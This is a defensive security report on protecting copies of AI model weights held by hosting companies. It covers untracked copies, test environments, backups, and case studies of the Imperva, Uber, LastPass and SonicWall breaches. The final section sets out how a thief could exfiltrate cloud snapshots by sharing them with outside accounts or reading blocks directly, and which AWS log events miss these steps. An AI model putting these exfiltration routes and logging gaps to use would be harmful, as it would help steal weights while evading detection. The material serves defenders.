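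The 2025 edition gives a rough idea of how few of these organisations had secret weights to lose. About 78 reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of these, 29% traced it to AI that a vendor ran as an online service, 26% to open-source models, 26% to models they had trained themselves and 19% to a vendor's model on their own premises. Secret weights would most likely be on the victim's machines in the last two groups, about 35 organisations in total. The last group, about 15 organisations, most closely matches the case of a developer whose weights are at a customer's site. Even if IBM had asked them about stolen weights, 15 answers would be too few to establish a rate.

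### How far to trust the figures

IBM's survey includes only organisations that suffered a breach and discovered it, so the 35% is a share of known breaches. It does not measure what share of organisations have shadow data or how likely a forgotten copy is to leak.

To work out that chance, IBM would also need to know what share of all data is unmanaged. Suppose, for simplicity, that each breach affected one storage location. The 35% would then mean that an unmanaged location was about five times as likely to be breached as a managed one if a tenth of all locations were unmanaged, but only about half as likely if half of them were.

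Restricting the sample to known breaches is a bigger problem for weights than for customer records. In the 2024 edition, attackers revealed 24% of the breaches, and outsiders such as security researchers or the police found another 34%. A criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, but someone who steals weights to use them has good reason to keep quiet, and outsiders may never see the stolen files.

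The costs are estimates. Ponemon asked people to mark a point on a line between a lower and an upper limit rather than collecting accounting records. IBM acknowledges that the sampling was not scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and that nobody tested whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. It also believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security. They may have less shadow data than others but may also be better at discovering that a breach involved it, so the direction of the error is unclear.

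The survey doesn't show that shadow data makes breaches last longer or cost more. Large organisations with complicated systems may have more forgotten data and also take longer to investigate. A longer investigation also gives staff more time to find forgotten copies. *Hidden risk of shadow data and shadow AI* says that the longer duration "inevitably resulted" in higher costs, which goes further than the survey can support. Shadow data could plausibly slow an investigation, though. IBM notes that incomplete or outdated inventories delay finding out what an attacker took, and a developer with a poor register of weight copies would face the same delay.

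IBM also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Guardium, a product for finding and monitoring sensitive data, and the same article recommends data security posture management (DSPM), software that searches an organisation's storage for such data. ComplexDiscovery says this interest doesn't make the data wrong, but that readers should keep it in mind. That seems right, especially for the claims about cost, which help to justify buying the products.

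### A survey from another seller of data security

Thales, another company that sells data-security products, found in a 2026 survey that only 34% of organisations know where all their data is, according to Fortune's *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (2026). The remaining 66% isn't directly comparable with IBM's 35%, because IBM counted breaches that involved unmanaged data, while Thales asked whether organisations knew where all their data was, whether or not it had been stolen.

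A company that has mislaid even one old archive doesn't know where *all* its data is, so Fortune's headline is stronger than the result. But some of the 34% may be overconfident, since a company can't easily know about a copy it has forgotten. Thales benefits from a low figure, just as IBM benefits from a high one.

### What carries over to weights

The surveys support the modest claim that organisations, including those with security teams, often lose track of data, and that some of this data ends up in breaches. IBM advises security teams to assume they have unmanaged data. This is sensible advice for any organisation that hosts AI models, even without the survey, because its software can automatically make many copies of them.

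These findings don't establish how often companies lose track of weight files. They could lose track of weights less often than ordinary data, since fewer people have access to weights and a terabyte is awkward to share through an unofficial application. They could also do so more often, because a developer may copy weights to 120 machines to make them load faster, which few companies do with a customer database. The cost figures don't apply to weights either. IBM's categories include customer notification, fines and lost business, and its average of $5.27 million is far below the reported cost of training a frontier model.

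According to Security Management, the 2026 edition found that attackers copied data onto removable media, such as a thumb drive, in nearly 10% of breaches. These breaches took 258 days, longer than those by any other method. This finding applies directly to hosts, where a limit on outgoing network traffic would not stop someone from copying weights this way.

A developer can get a better estimate than any survey offers by checking a random sample of a host's storage. Suppose a host has 2,000 disks, buckets and snapshots that should not contain weights, and an auditor checks 60 of them at random. If three contain weights, the best estimate for the whole host is about 100, and a full search is clearly worthwhile. If none do, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 5%, which still allows for almost 100 untracked copies. A small sample can show that a host has a serious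 problem, but because a thief needs only one copy, a developer would also want to know that none remain, and only a full search could come close to establishing that.

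## Copies in development, test and staging environments

An auditor looking for untracked weights could start with the host's non-production environments, including staging systems, where engineers test a release before deploying it. The earlier illustrative count included only one staging copy, but it was among the easiest for a security team to overlook.

### Why engineers copy real data

Invented data is a poor guide to how software will behave in use. Chilson (2018), then acting chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, pointed out in *A Lesson from Uber* that real records contain errors, odd variations and inconsistencies that are hard to make up. The database consultant Ozar (2024) reports in *What's In Your Development Database?* that clients who test with invented records struggle to reproduce some slowdowns because the records are too evenly distributed. One reader replied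 that development teams at a former employer would accept nothing less than a copy of the production database, and another reported needing the exact data to track down faults.

Engineers who serve AI models have similar reasons to copy real weights into test environments. A fault may appear only with particular weights, for instance when a lower-precision format can't hold an unusually large number. A team moving a model to new processors wants to know whether the model's answers are still as good. The real files are also the easiest to find for a trial migration to another cloud.

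### Why the controls are weaker

The FTC comment compares a development environment to a bank under construction, and testing with real customer data to storing gold there. The builders fence the site but don't lock every door inside, because they need to move around and some of the walls aren't up yet. This works if the fence holds, but the relaxed rules inside can make people careless about the fence too.

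Automated tests also need passwords or keys that work without a person present, so engineers save them in scripts and on test machines, where they can remain valid for years. A team with a small test budget is less likely to pay for data-access logs. When the project ends and its engineers move on, there may be nobody who feels responsible for what they left behind.

Unlike a customer database, frontier weights take many expensive GPUs to run, so a working test system shows up in somebody's budget. But storing the weights takes only a disk, and the files can stay there after the team has given the GPUs back.

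### Imperva's test snapshot

Anand's *Security Incident Update* is the company's own account of how a thief copied a database snapshot from Imperva, which sells security software for websites and databases. In 2017, as its website firewall was quickly gaining customers, Imperva began moving its user database to a managed service at AWS. While evaluating the service, its developers made a snapshot for testing, with data up to 15 September 2017. They also created an internal machine that was accessible from the internet and held an administrative key to the AWS account. The thief broke into the machine, took the key and used it to copy the snapshot in October 2018.

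The test snapshot was about 13 months old at the time of the theft. Imperva learned of the theft ten months later, on 20 August 2019, when an outsider sent it the stolen data and asked for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw. The company told the public a week later.

Imperva had turned on AWS's management log and threat-detection service about two years before Anand wrote, and it fed both into its central monitoring system. Investigators later used logs to date the theft, so a record of it had existed for ten months without anyone acting on it. In the second quarter of 2018, the company also began requiring a second login step for the AWS console. Anand concedes that this would not have stopped the thief, who used a program's key and did not need to log in to the console.

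The stolen key belonged to one of Imperva's production accounts, so an auditor who searched only the accounts labelled "test" could have missed the snapshot. An auditor could miss copies of model weights in the same way.

Imperva has since put new internal machines behind a private network by default, shut down unused machines and increased checks on who reads snapshots. Its customers changed more than 13,000 passwords and replaced more than 13,500 security certificates, which made much of the stolen data useless. Stolen weights, by contrast, lose their value only gradually, as newer models overtake them.

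### Uber's backups

A development environment can lead a thief to data stored elsewhere, as happened at Uber. The FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, a complaint that ended in a settlement, says Uber kept full and partial database backups in Amazon's object storage. Until about September 2014, all its engineers and programs could use a single key that gave full control over everything there. One engineer posted that key publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In May 2014 an intruder used it to open a file with more than 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers, and Uber didn't find out until September.

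The second theft was much larger. An engineer had put another storage key in plain text in code in a private GitHub repository. Uber's engineers used their own GitHub accounts to access that code, and the company did not ban reused passwords or require a second login step. The intruders said they got in with passwords from earlier breaches at other companies. Between 13 October and 15 November 2016 they downloaded 16 files, which included 25.6 million names and email addresses and 607,000 names and driver's licence numbers. Nearly all of this data was in unencrypted backups and dated from before July 2015, so the backups were probably more than a year old.

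Uber discovered the second theft around 14 November 2016, when one of the attackers wrote to demand a six-figure sum. It paid $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and did not tell the public or the FTC for a year. The settlement described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2018) requires Uber to consider the security of software testing, access keys and cloud storage when it assesses privacy risks.

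RAND describes the backups as being in a non-production environment, but according to the complaint, they were in Uber's general cloud storage. The weakness in development was that engineers wrote and tested software that could connect to that storage, and left the key in their code. A test system with no weight files can still hold a key to the bucket that stores the primary copy, so anyone auditing a host has to look for keys as well as files.

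### How common the practice is

Several companies have surveyed the use of production data in test systems. Perforce's *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2025) and its 2026 successor disclose the most about their methods. Perforce (2026) ran the later survey with the firm Hanover Research. Perforce's *Respondents Snapshot* (2026) shows that 89% of respondents worked at organisations with at least 5,000 employees, and its *High Confidence, Persistent Risk* (2026) reports the results on regulated data. For its *2025 State of the Database Landscape* (2025), Redgate asked database practitioners how they handle sensitive data in testing. Ozar polled blog readers and social media followers.

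| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perforce, 2025 | 280 business leaders | "How often does your organization work with sensitive data in the following environments?" | 95% at least sometimes use it in software testing |
| Perforce, 2026 | 518 business leaders | "Does your organization have data in non-production environments" that falls under any of the listed privacy rules? | 99.5% or more do |
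| Redgate, 2025 | Database practitioners | Approach to sensitive data in testing | 38% mask it, 33% limit it to certain users, 16% use synthetic data, 14% have no approach |
| Ozar, 2024 | Readers who chose to take part | Whether developers work with production data, synthetic data "or something in between" | About half use unaltered production data |

Perforce's figures are so high partly because both surveys covered only people whose organisations handle sensitive consumer data. Perforce also counts analytics and AI training as non-production, so a respondent could answer yes to the 2026 question even if their organisation had no real data in a test system. The 2025 question is specifically about testing, but it doesn't distinguish between masked and unmasked data.

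About half is a more believable figure for unmasked data. In Redgate's survey, organisations that only limit access and those with no approach together make up 47%, close to Ozar's result from a different group of people. Ozar's 2019 figure was about two-thirds, so the practice may be declining.

The surveys' figures for breaches and thefts vary much more. Perforce asked whether organisations had suffered a breach or theft of sensitive data in non-production environments, and 60% said yes in 2025 but only 34% in 2026. The two samples differ, so the drop doesn't show that security improved. K2view's *The 2026 State of Enterprise Data Compliance* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations had a "sensitive data incident" outside production within three years. According to K2view's press release (2026), most were internal compliance failures, and only 7% of organisations had a confirmed breach.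 Neither document gives the sample size or the wording of the questions. Perforce, Redgate and K2view all sell tools for managing or masking test data, so they benefit when the problem looks large.

In Perforce's 2026 survey, 99% of organisations had a masking policy for non-production data, but 84% allowed exceptions. Some exceptions are mild, such as copying only the fields that a test needs. Allowing an exception if the business accepts the risk, as 29% do, is more worrying because a team in a hurry could justify almost any copy that way.

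None of these surveys covered weights, but they show that large organisations commonly copy valuable data into test systems, even when they have a policy against it. A developer should therefore ask each host about test copies rather than assume that a contract or policy has prevented them.

### What can stand in for real weights

Organisations usually protect personal data in test copies by masking it, which means replacing names and numbers with realistic false ones, or by generating synthetic records. *The Third Annual State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (Perforce, 2026) found that 86% of organisations permanently mask some of their test copies and 51% use synthetic data.

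Masking doesn't work for weights. A customer record with a false name is still good enough for many tests, but a weight file has no separate sensitive part to replace. If an engineer changes the numbers enough to make them worthless to a thief, the model no longer gives the answers that a quality test measures. Many tests don't measure answers, though, and engineers can run those with something other than the real weights.

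| Substitute | What it can test | What it cannot test | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights of the same shape | Loading time, memory use, network traffic, recovery from failures, speed for answers of a fixed length | Answer quality, natural answer length, some speed-ups | The model's architecture |
| A smaller public model | Logins, request formats, logging, billing, release scripts | Speed and memory use at full size, division among many GPUs, the large model's answers | Nothing secret |
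| Calls to the guarded production service | Answer quality, refusals, the effect of new instructions or filters | A converted version that is not yet in production, or faults that would disrupt users | Access to answers until someone cancels the key |

**Random weights** suit load tests and most migration trials. A file of random numbers takes as long to move as a real weight file of the same size and fills the same amount of GPU memory. The tester has to set the length of the answers, because a model with random weights produces gibberish and may not stop at a natural point.

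Speed measurements made with random weights can still be misleading. Many large models send each token to only a few of their internal sections, called experts. Random weights distribute tokens differently from trained weights, so a load test could miss an expert that real traffic would overload. Some services have a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check. A large model with random weights would reject nearly all of these drafts, so the service would look slower than it is.

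Engineers should generate the random numbers from scratch, because adding a little noise to the real weights may leave a working model. A properly random file still shows how many layers the model has and how large they are, so it should stay confidential, but leaking it is far less serious than leaking the weights.

A smaller public model is enough for integration tests, which check that the parts of a service work together. Testing the billing system, for example, doesn't require high-quality answers. A developer's own small model is a worse choice, because its weights may be secret too.

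**Calls to the production service** let testers measure the model's real answers without having the weights. The developer can cancel a stolen test key, but until then the thief could use the answers to train an imitation, which RAND lists as a separate route of attack. Each test key therefore needs a usage limit.

Engineers need the real weights to test a model they have converted to lower precision or adapted to new processors, because the production service still runs the old version. The safest place for this test is a separate area with the same access rules, encryption and logs as production, where testers can send prompts and read answers but cannot copy files. This creates another copy of the weights, but the host can list it in the register and give it an owner.

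### Reviewing a test environment that holds weights

The reviewer should first check who can read the copy, whether its key is stored separately, whether the data-access log is on and whether anyone can reach the machine from the internet. The copy then needs an answer to each of these questions:

1. **Who asked for it?** The answer should be a named person who still works there, since a team can dissolve or change its name. If nobody claims the copy within a few days, the reviewer blocks access to it and arranges its deletion.
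2. **Which test needs it?** The requester names the test and explains why random weights, a smaller model or the production service would give the wrong result. "We might need it again" is not a test.
3. **When does it expire?** The date should follow the end of the test by days, and an extension should require a fresh reason. With a 30-day limit, Imperva's snapshot would have been gone about a year before the thief came for it.
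4. **Who checks that it is gone?** This should be someone other than the requester. The checker also looks for snapshots, machine images and caches that the test environment made while the weights were there, and records the date in the register only once those are gone too.

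## Backups and disaster-recovery replicas as theft targets

Nearly all the files that intruders downloaded from Uber in 2016 were old database backups. A thief has good reasons to prefer a backup to the live system. A database backup has to be complete, whereas someone querying the live database may get only a few records at a time. Staff may not open a backup for months, and organisations often keep one for years, so a thief has plenty of time to find it. Administrators need access to backups in an emergency, and many organisations store them in another building or with another company so that one fire can't destroy everything. The team that monitors the live system may not monitor the backups.

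Backups of model weights attract thieves mainly because fewer people watch them. A backup's completeness matters less for weights than for other data, since a serving machine also holds the whole model.

### The LastPass theft

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted files called vaults. In 2022 a thief copied backups of these vaults, in one of the best-documented backup thefts. *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023), by the company's chief executive, describes what the thief took. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, explains how the thief reached the backups.

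LastPass ran its service from its own data centres and used Amazon's object storage only for backups. It encrypted the backups, so a thief needed three secrets to download and read them.

| Secret | Purpose | Where LastPass kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key | Decrypts the backups | In a source-code repository, in encrypted form |
| Unlocking key | Decrypts the storage key | In the work vaults of four senior engineers |
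| Access key | Allows downloads from Amazon's storage | In the work vault of at least one of those engineers |

Amazon's threat-detection service revealed the first break-in on 11 August 2022, when it detected attempts to run unauthorized commands from a software developer's account. A thief had taken over the developer's company laptop and, after the developer logged in, entered the development environment, which held no customer data. The thief copied 14 of about 200 source-code repositories there, and those 14 contained the encrypted storage key.

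On 12 August a thief broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers. The ICO had no proof that the same people carried out both break-ins, but Toubba says that information from the first helped identify targets for the second. The computer was running an old version of Plex, a media-streaming program, with a known security flaw. The thief used it to install software that recorded keystrokes, and so learned the master password to the engineer's work vault. A stolen cookie, a small file that marked the device as trusted, got the thief past the second login step. The vault contained both the unlocking key and the access key.

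LastPass was still dealing with the first break-in and did not know about the second. It replaced its access keys between 16 and 18 August, but on 20 August the thief exported the contents of the engineer's vault, which presumably included the new keys. LastPass initially thought the storage key was safe because the thief had only an encrypted version of it. It replaced that key later, during a six-week rebuild of the development environment.

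According to the ICO, Amazon's logs show that the thief copied backup data between 19 August and 22 September. *LastPass breach update* (2023), a critical blog post, quotes LastPass as saying that the thief copied five pieces of the vault database between 8 and 22 September. Alberta OIPC's *LastPass Technologies Canada ULC*, a notice from a Canadian privacy regulator, gives the same dates as LastPass. Both date ranges can be right if the thief took other customer data first.

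On 15 September, while the copying was going on, Toubba told customers there was no evidence that the August break-in had involved customer data. LastPass had not yet discovered the second break-in, so his statement covered only the first.

### Four months to a confirmed theft

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since copying began |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Copying begins | 0 |
| 22 September | Copying ends | 34 |
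| 15 October | First alert about the second break-in | 57 |
| 22 October | Second alert | 64 |
| 26 October | Last known activity by the thief | 68 |
| 2 November | LastPass's security team learns of the alerts | 75 |
| 27 November | Investigators conclude that the thief may have reached personal data | 100 |
| 15 December | Amazon confirms that the thief took the backup database | 118 |

The delay between 15 October and 2 November occurred because the people emailed about the alert were unsure who should investigate. The staff who first handled it couldn't tell whether the activity was legitimate, so they followed procedure and wrote to the cloud infrastructure email list. LastPass was separating from its sister company, GoTo, and only one person on the list worked for LastPass.

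A faster response could have shut the thief out up to 11 days sooner, but it would not have protected the backups, because the thief had finished copying them 23 days before the first alert.

More seriously, five weeks of copying set off no alert. Decipher's *LastPass attacker compromised employee's personal machine* quotes LastPass as saying that logging and alerting were on. But the thief used an engineer's valid credentials in a shared storage environment, so the downloads were hard to tell apart from normal work. According to SC Media, the alerts came when the thief tried to use cloud permissions for unauthorised activity. As at Imperva, logs helped investigators date the theft afterwards but did not lead anyone to stop it.

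A recovery copy of weights could be easier to monitor. If the developer keeps it in an account used for nothing else, the only legitimate reads are real recoveries and planned tests. Any other read should set off an alarm, even one made with a valid key. The alarm should go to a named person at the developer as well as to the host, particularly if either company is reorganising.

### The regulator's findings and the fine

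The ICO found that LastPass broke UK data-protection law by letting employees open their work vaults on personal devices, and by letting them link their personal and work vaults so that one master password opened both. The ICO accepted that requiring company devices would not have removed the risk, since the first break-in began on a company laptop, but concluded that a managed device with only approved software would have made the second one much less likely.

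The fine was £1,228,283, down from the £2,696,745 the ICO first proposed. This is about 75 pence for each of the 1,631,410 UK customers whose email addresses the thief obtained. The thief also took vault data belonging to about 1.2 million of these customers, most of it still encrypted. The ICO rated the infringements low in seriousness, partly because of that encryption and partly because it found no evidence of material harm.

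When the ICO announced its fine against LastPass, it sensibly advised organisations to restrict access to specific groups of users where they identify a risk (*Password manager provider fined*, 2025), but LastPass had already limited the unlocking key to four people. A developer that asks a host how many administrators can reach a backup should also ask which computers they use to reach it.

### Losses after the theft

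American investigators connected the LastPass theft to much larger losses. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that US prosecutors seized about $24 million after a $150 million cryptocurrency theft in January 2024. In the court filing, a Secret Service agent wrote that the thieves had probably used a password stolen from the victim's online password manager. The passages KrebsOnSecurity quotes don't name LastPass, but the description matches the 2022 breach. LastPass replied that law enforcement had shown it no conclusive evidence of a link.

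TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, linked more than $35 million in stolen funds to the 2022 LastPass breach in *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*. About $7 million of that came from a wave of thefts identified in September 2025, three years after the backups were copied. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites another investigator's figure of $12.38 million for two days in December 2024, which may overlap with TRM's total. Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025) reports that LastPass denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay at least $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million for cryptocurrency losses.

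The evidence linking the cryptocurrency thefts to the LastPass breach is circumstantial but fairly strong. According to KrebsOnSecurity, researchers who worked with dozens of victims found no sign of the email or phone attacks that usually come before such thefts. All the victims had stored the secret phrase for their cryptocurrency in LastPass before the breach. The ICO, investigating the effect on UK customers, saw no evidence that anyone had read a vault's contents, but a thief who opens a stolen vault on their own computer leaves no trace at LastPass.

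A thief who has a copy of a vault can keep guessing its master password for years. LastPass slowed this down by requiring many rounds of computation for each guess, 100,100 by default in 2022. But *LastPass breach update* describes an old test account still set to 5,000 rounds, which means each guess takes about a twentieth of the computation, and reports that some accounts were set to a single round.

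### Why the encryption failed for some data and not the rest

The stolen database had two layers of encryption. LastPass held the keys to the outer layer, which was the only protection for customers' names, addresses and email addresses, and the thief could read all of these. The inner layer protected saved passwords and notes with each customer's master password. LastPass never had the master passwords, so the thief could not steal them from the company. The inner layer seems to have failed only for customers whose master passwords the thief could guess.

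Toubba says the thief also took an encrypted backup of a database used for second login steps, and stole its key even though LastPass had kept it separately. IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked* reports that the thief also took encrypted backups from GoTo and a key to some of them.

Three secrets protected LastPass's backups, but a thief had to break into only two computers, a developer's laptop and an engineer's home computer, to obtain a backup and everything needed to read it. LastPass could truthfully have told an auditor that its backups were encrypted and that it kept the keys separately. It would have been better for the auditor to ask how many computers a thief had to break into.

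A developer can protect a recovery copy of its weights by encrypting it before sending it to the host and keeping the key itself. This wouldn't work for a serving copy, because processors need readable weights, but nobody needs to read a recovery copy until there is an emergency. The host's administrators could then copy or lose the file without exposing the model. However, someone at the developer must be available at any hour to release the key, and once they do, the host has a readable copy.

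This key should be long and random, not derived from a password, so that guessing it is infeasible. A thief could still keep the encrypted file and try to steal the key later. If a developer learns that someone has taken an encrypted copy but not the key, it should re-encrypt its remaining copies under a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, so that the stolen file stays unreadable.

### The SonicWall backups

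In 2025 an attacker stole backups from SonicWall, a firewall maker that stored customers' firewall settings in a cloud backup service. In September, *SonicWall Releases Advisory for Customers after Security Incident* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that the attacker had used brute-force methods on SonicWall's customer portal and reached the files of "a subset of customers". On 8 October, according to SecurityWeek, the company revised its account to say that the attacker had reached all the firewall settings files in the service. A week later, NCSC New Zealand's *MySonicWall cloud backup file incident* (2025) gave organisations there the revised account.

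The passwords in the files were encrypted, but SonicWall warned that the stolen files could make targeted attacks more likely. The security firm Mandiant investigated and attributed the theft to a state-sponsored group. SonicWall reported in *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience* that the group reached only backup files in one cloud environment, not the company's other systems or source code.

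Firewall settings are small files, so copying every customer's would take far less time than copying one large model. But a host that backs up all its customers through one service may still expose several developers' models to a single break-in, and the first estimate of what a thief took can be much too low. If a host tells a developer that someone has reached some of its backups, the developer should assume that its weights were among them until there is log evidence that they were not.

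### Whether a host needs to back up weights

Companies back up customer databases every night because the data changes every day. Finished model weights don't change, so the thirtieth nightly backup holds the same numbers as the first. It is of almost no use to the owner, but it gives a thief another copy to steal.

The developer needs a second copy, since replacing a lost model could mean training it again, but it needs few beyond that. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, adding a third copy lowers the chance of losing every copy from 0.01% to 0.0001%, but raises the chance that at least one is stolen from about 2% to about 3%.

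| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 9.6% |

If each copy of the weights independently has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, a second copy cuts the risk of losing the model by a factor of 100 and roughly doubles the risk of theft. By the tenth copy, almost no risk of loss remains, but each copy still adds nearly a percentage point to the risk of theft. In practice, these events aren't independent. If one administrator can delete both copies, the second protects against little more than a failed disk, so someone else should control it.

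Unlike the developer, a host that loses the weights can ask for them again. It may not need its own backup if the developer keeps a primary copy and a recovery copy and can deliver the model quickly.

| Event | Where the host can get the weights | Value of a separate backup at the host |
|---|---|---|
| A serving machine fails | Another machine or the object-storage copy | None |
| An engineer deletes the object-storage copy | Another region, a local cache or the developer | Small |
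| A whole region goes offline | Regions already serving the model | Small, unless processors are waiting in a region without the weights |
| Ransomware damages the host's storage | The developer | Some, if the intruder can't reach the backup |
| The connection to the developer fails during another emergency | Any copy that survives at the host | Large |

The host should still back up its configuration, software and customer records, all of which change. Engineers should keep weights on separate disks and leave those disks out of the backup schedule.

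Training is another exception because weights change throughout a run, and a developer that loses its latest checkpoint may have to repeat days of work. The developer needs frequent checkpoints during the run but can delete most of them once the final model is safely stored.

### How long redelivery takes

The main reason to keep replicas is to shorten recovery time. The time needed to send a model is its size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds.

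| Connection speed | 1 TB model | 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |

At ten gigabits per second, a host could probably recover the weights before its engineers finished diagnosing the fault. These times cover only one transfer. If 120 machines each fetched a 1 TB model over the same ten-gigabit connection, they would need almost 27 hours, so the host should fetch the model once and then copy it from one machine to another. The host must also check that the file is intact, load it and perhaps convert it for its own processors.

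A developer that limits outgoing traffic to slow down thieves slows its own recovery just as much. It could set up a fast connection to each host that stays closed until two people approve its use. Or it could store an encrypted recovery copy at the host in advance and send only the key, which is so small that the limit would hardly matter.

### When a replica is worth the risk

A replica in another region is useful only if there are processors there to run the model. In the earlier illustrative count, the host served the model from three regions and kept a recovery copy in a fourth. If one serving region failed, the other two would still have the weights, so the host would be short of processors rather than copies. The fourth copy would be worth keeping if the host had reserved processors in that region and had promised customers to restore service within minutes. Otherwise, the host could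 delete it and send the weights there when processors became available.

Replicas are also a weak defence against ransomware, in which intruders scramble or delete files and demand money to restore them, because some replication systems copy the damage too. A backup with a locked retention period is much safer, though the lock delays deletion. The developer can keep one such backup for every host. After a ransomware attack, a host has to find clean machines and make sure the intruder is gone, which usually takes much longer than a two-hour transfer of the weights. Sending the weights before that work is done would give the intruder another chance to steal them.

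The strongest objection to relying on the developer to resend the weights is that this may fail when a host needs it. The developer's systems could be down, or the only person who can approve the transfer could be asleep. A developer should rehearse the process before it asks a host to give up its backups. The host starts the model in an empty region using only what the developer sends, and both companies record how long it takes and who had to approve each step. If it takes six hours and the service can be down for only one, the host has a good reason to keep a replica, preferably encrypted with a key that the developer holds. If it takes 40 minutes, the host can start deleting its backups, beginning with the copy made for the rehearsal.

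## Snapshots and machine images shared with outside accounts

On Amazon's cloud, a host that wants a recovery copy under separate control can share a snapshot with a second account. The host adds that account's 12-digit number to the snapshot's permissions, and the second account can then create its own disk from the snapshot. AWS warns that this gives the second account all the data in the snapshot. The original doesn't change and stays in the region where the host made it, so the host must copy it to another region before sharing it there.

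Companies can share snapshots with a second account so that their data survives if someone takes over the first. AWS describes an arrangement in which the first account takes snapshots on a schedule and shares them with an isolated account, which copies them automatically. Companies also share machine images so that several teams can start identical machines. Each account once had to keep its own copy of an encrypted image, but according to AWS, an account can now start machines directly from the shared image, which saves storage.

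Investigators also use snapshots to preserve a hacked machine's disk as evidence because, as the security research company Securosis points out, nobody can edit a snapshot. If that machine had a model cached on its disk and the host shares the snapshot with an outside investigator, the investigator's company now has the weights.

### Why the owner's network shows no large transfer

When an outside account copies a shared snapshot, the provider moves the data between its own storage systems. The owner's machines send nothing, so a limit on the owner's outgoing traffic doesn't affect the copy. A thief can then download the data from the outside account, where the owner has no limits or logs.

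MITRE, an American non-profit, includes this behaviour in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) explains that defenders who look for large transfers out of the cloud may not be watching for transfers to another account at the same provider. One countermeasure it lists is filtering network traffic to untrusted parts of the cloud. Filtering can stop a program on the owner's machines from sending files there, but it wouldn't stop a thief from sharing a snapshot, because the data never passes through the owner's filters.

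### What a thief needs

The thief first needs control of a user or program that is allowed to change the snapshot's permissions. A stolen administrative key, like the one taken from Imperva, would normally be enough. Securosis notes that snapshot sharing works outside the access policies that govern most other sharing between accounts. Each snapshot has its own list of permitted accounts, so an auditor would have to check 14 lists for the build disk in the earlier example.

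The next obstacle is encryption. An unencrypted snapshot needs no key, so permission to share it is enough.

If a snapshot is encrypted under the default key that Amazon manages, the owner can't share it. But AWS offers customers an automated tool that copies the snapshot under a new key, which the customer manages, and shares the copy. A thief with equally broad permissions could get the same result, although the extra steps would add entries to the log.

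A snapshot encrypted with an owner-managed key can be shared, but the outside account also needs permission to use the key. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* lists the actions that the owner must allow. AWS also requires the outside account to give its own user permission to use the key. A thief would control that account, so only the owner's permission is a barrier, and it is a strong one only if different people control the snapshot and the key.

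Amazon instructs the receiving account to encrypt its copy with its own key. If the owner later cancels the original key, that copy is unaffected.

Finally, the theft works only if no organisation-wide rule forbids sharing with outside accounts. Amazon has a setting that blocks public sharing, but snapshots can still leave the company when it is on, because the setting allows sharing with named accounts.

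### What the owner's log records

Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, records some stages of a snapshot theft by default. *Stealing an EBS snapshot by creating a snapshot and sharing it*, by the monitoring software vendor Datadog, identifies the events for creating and sharing a snapshot. Amazon's documentation covers the later stages.

| What happens | Event in the owner's log | Logged by default? |
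|---|---|---|
| Someone creates a snapshot | CreateSnapshot | Yes |
| Someone adds an outside account to its permissions | ModifySnapshotAttribute | Yes |
| The outside account copies the snapshot | SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated | Yes |
| The outside account makes a disk from it | SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated | Yes |
| A user in the owner's account reads its blocks directly | GetSnapshotBlock | No, and logging costs extra |
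| The outside account reads its blocks directly | None | No, and the owner can't turn it on |

Direct reading means fetching a snapshot's contents block by block, without first creating a disk from it. AWS introduced it for companies that make backup and recovery products. *Open Source Tool Release*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a thief with the right permission could download a snapshot straight to their own computer. The thief wouldn't have to share the snapshot with an outside account, and a traffic limit on the owner's machines wouldn't slow the download because the data would come from Amazon's service.

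Each block is 512 kilobytes, so reading a full 1 TB snapshot takes about 1.9 million requests. A burst of that size would be hard to overlook in the data-access log, but AWS's *Logging data events* confirms that this logging is off by default. Unless the owner has turned it on, their log contains none of the requests.

Direct reading of snapshots became available in December 2019, but AWS (2021) announced logging of it only in July 2021. Until then, owners could see when someone created, copied or shared a snapshot but not when someone read its blocks. An auditor who reads Unit 42's article today could miss this gap, because the article says that the customer's log records all such reading.

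When an outside account reads a snapshot shared with it, AWS doesn't send those data events to the snapshot's owner, even if the owner pays for the data-access log. The outside account could read the whole model, and the only sign of the theft in the owner's log would be the earlier permission change. That makes the permission change the most important event to watch.

Amazon's free event history goes back only 90 days. Imperva learned of its theft after ten months, when such a history would no longer have covered it. Owners can keep management events for longer, and Amazon delivers one copy of them free, charging only for storage, so a host has little excuse not to keep them.

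Machine images and database snapshots need their own alerts. Splunk's *Aws Ami Shared Public* recommends watching for changes to an image's permissions. Datadog's *Stealing an RDS database by creating a snapshot and sharing it* lists a separate event for database snapshots. A host that watches only disk snapshots could miss someone sharing a machine image that contains the same weights.

### Azure and Google Cloud

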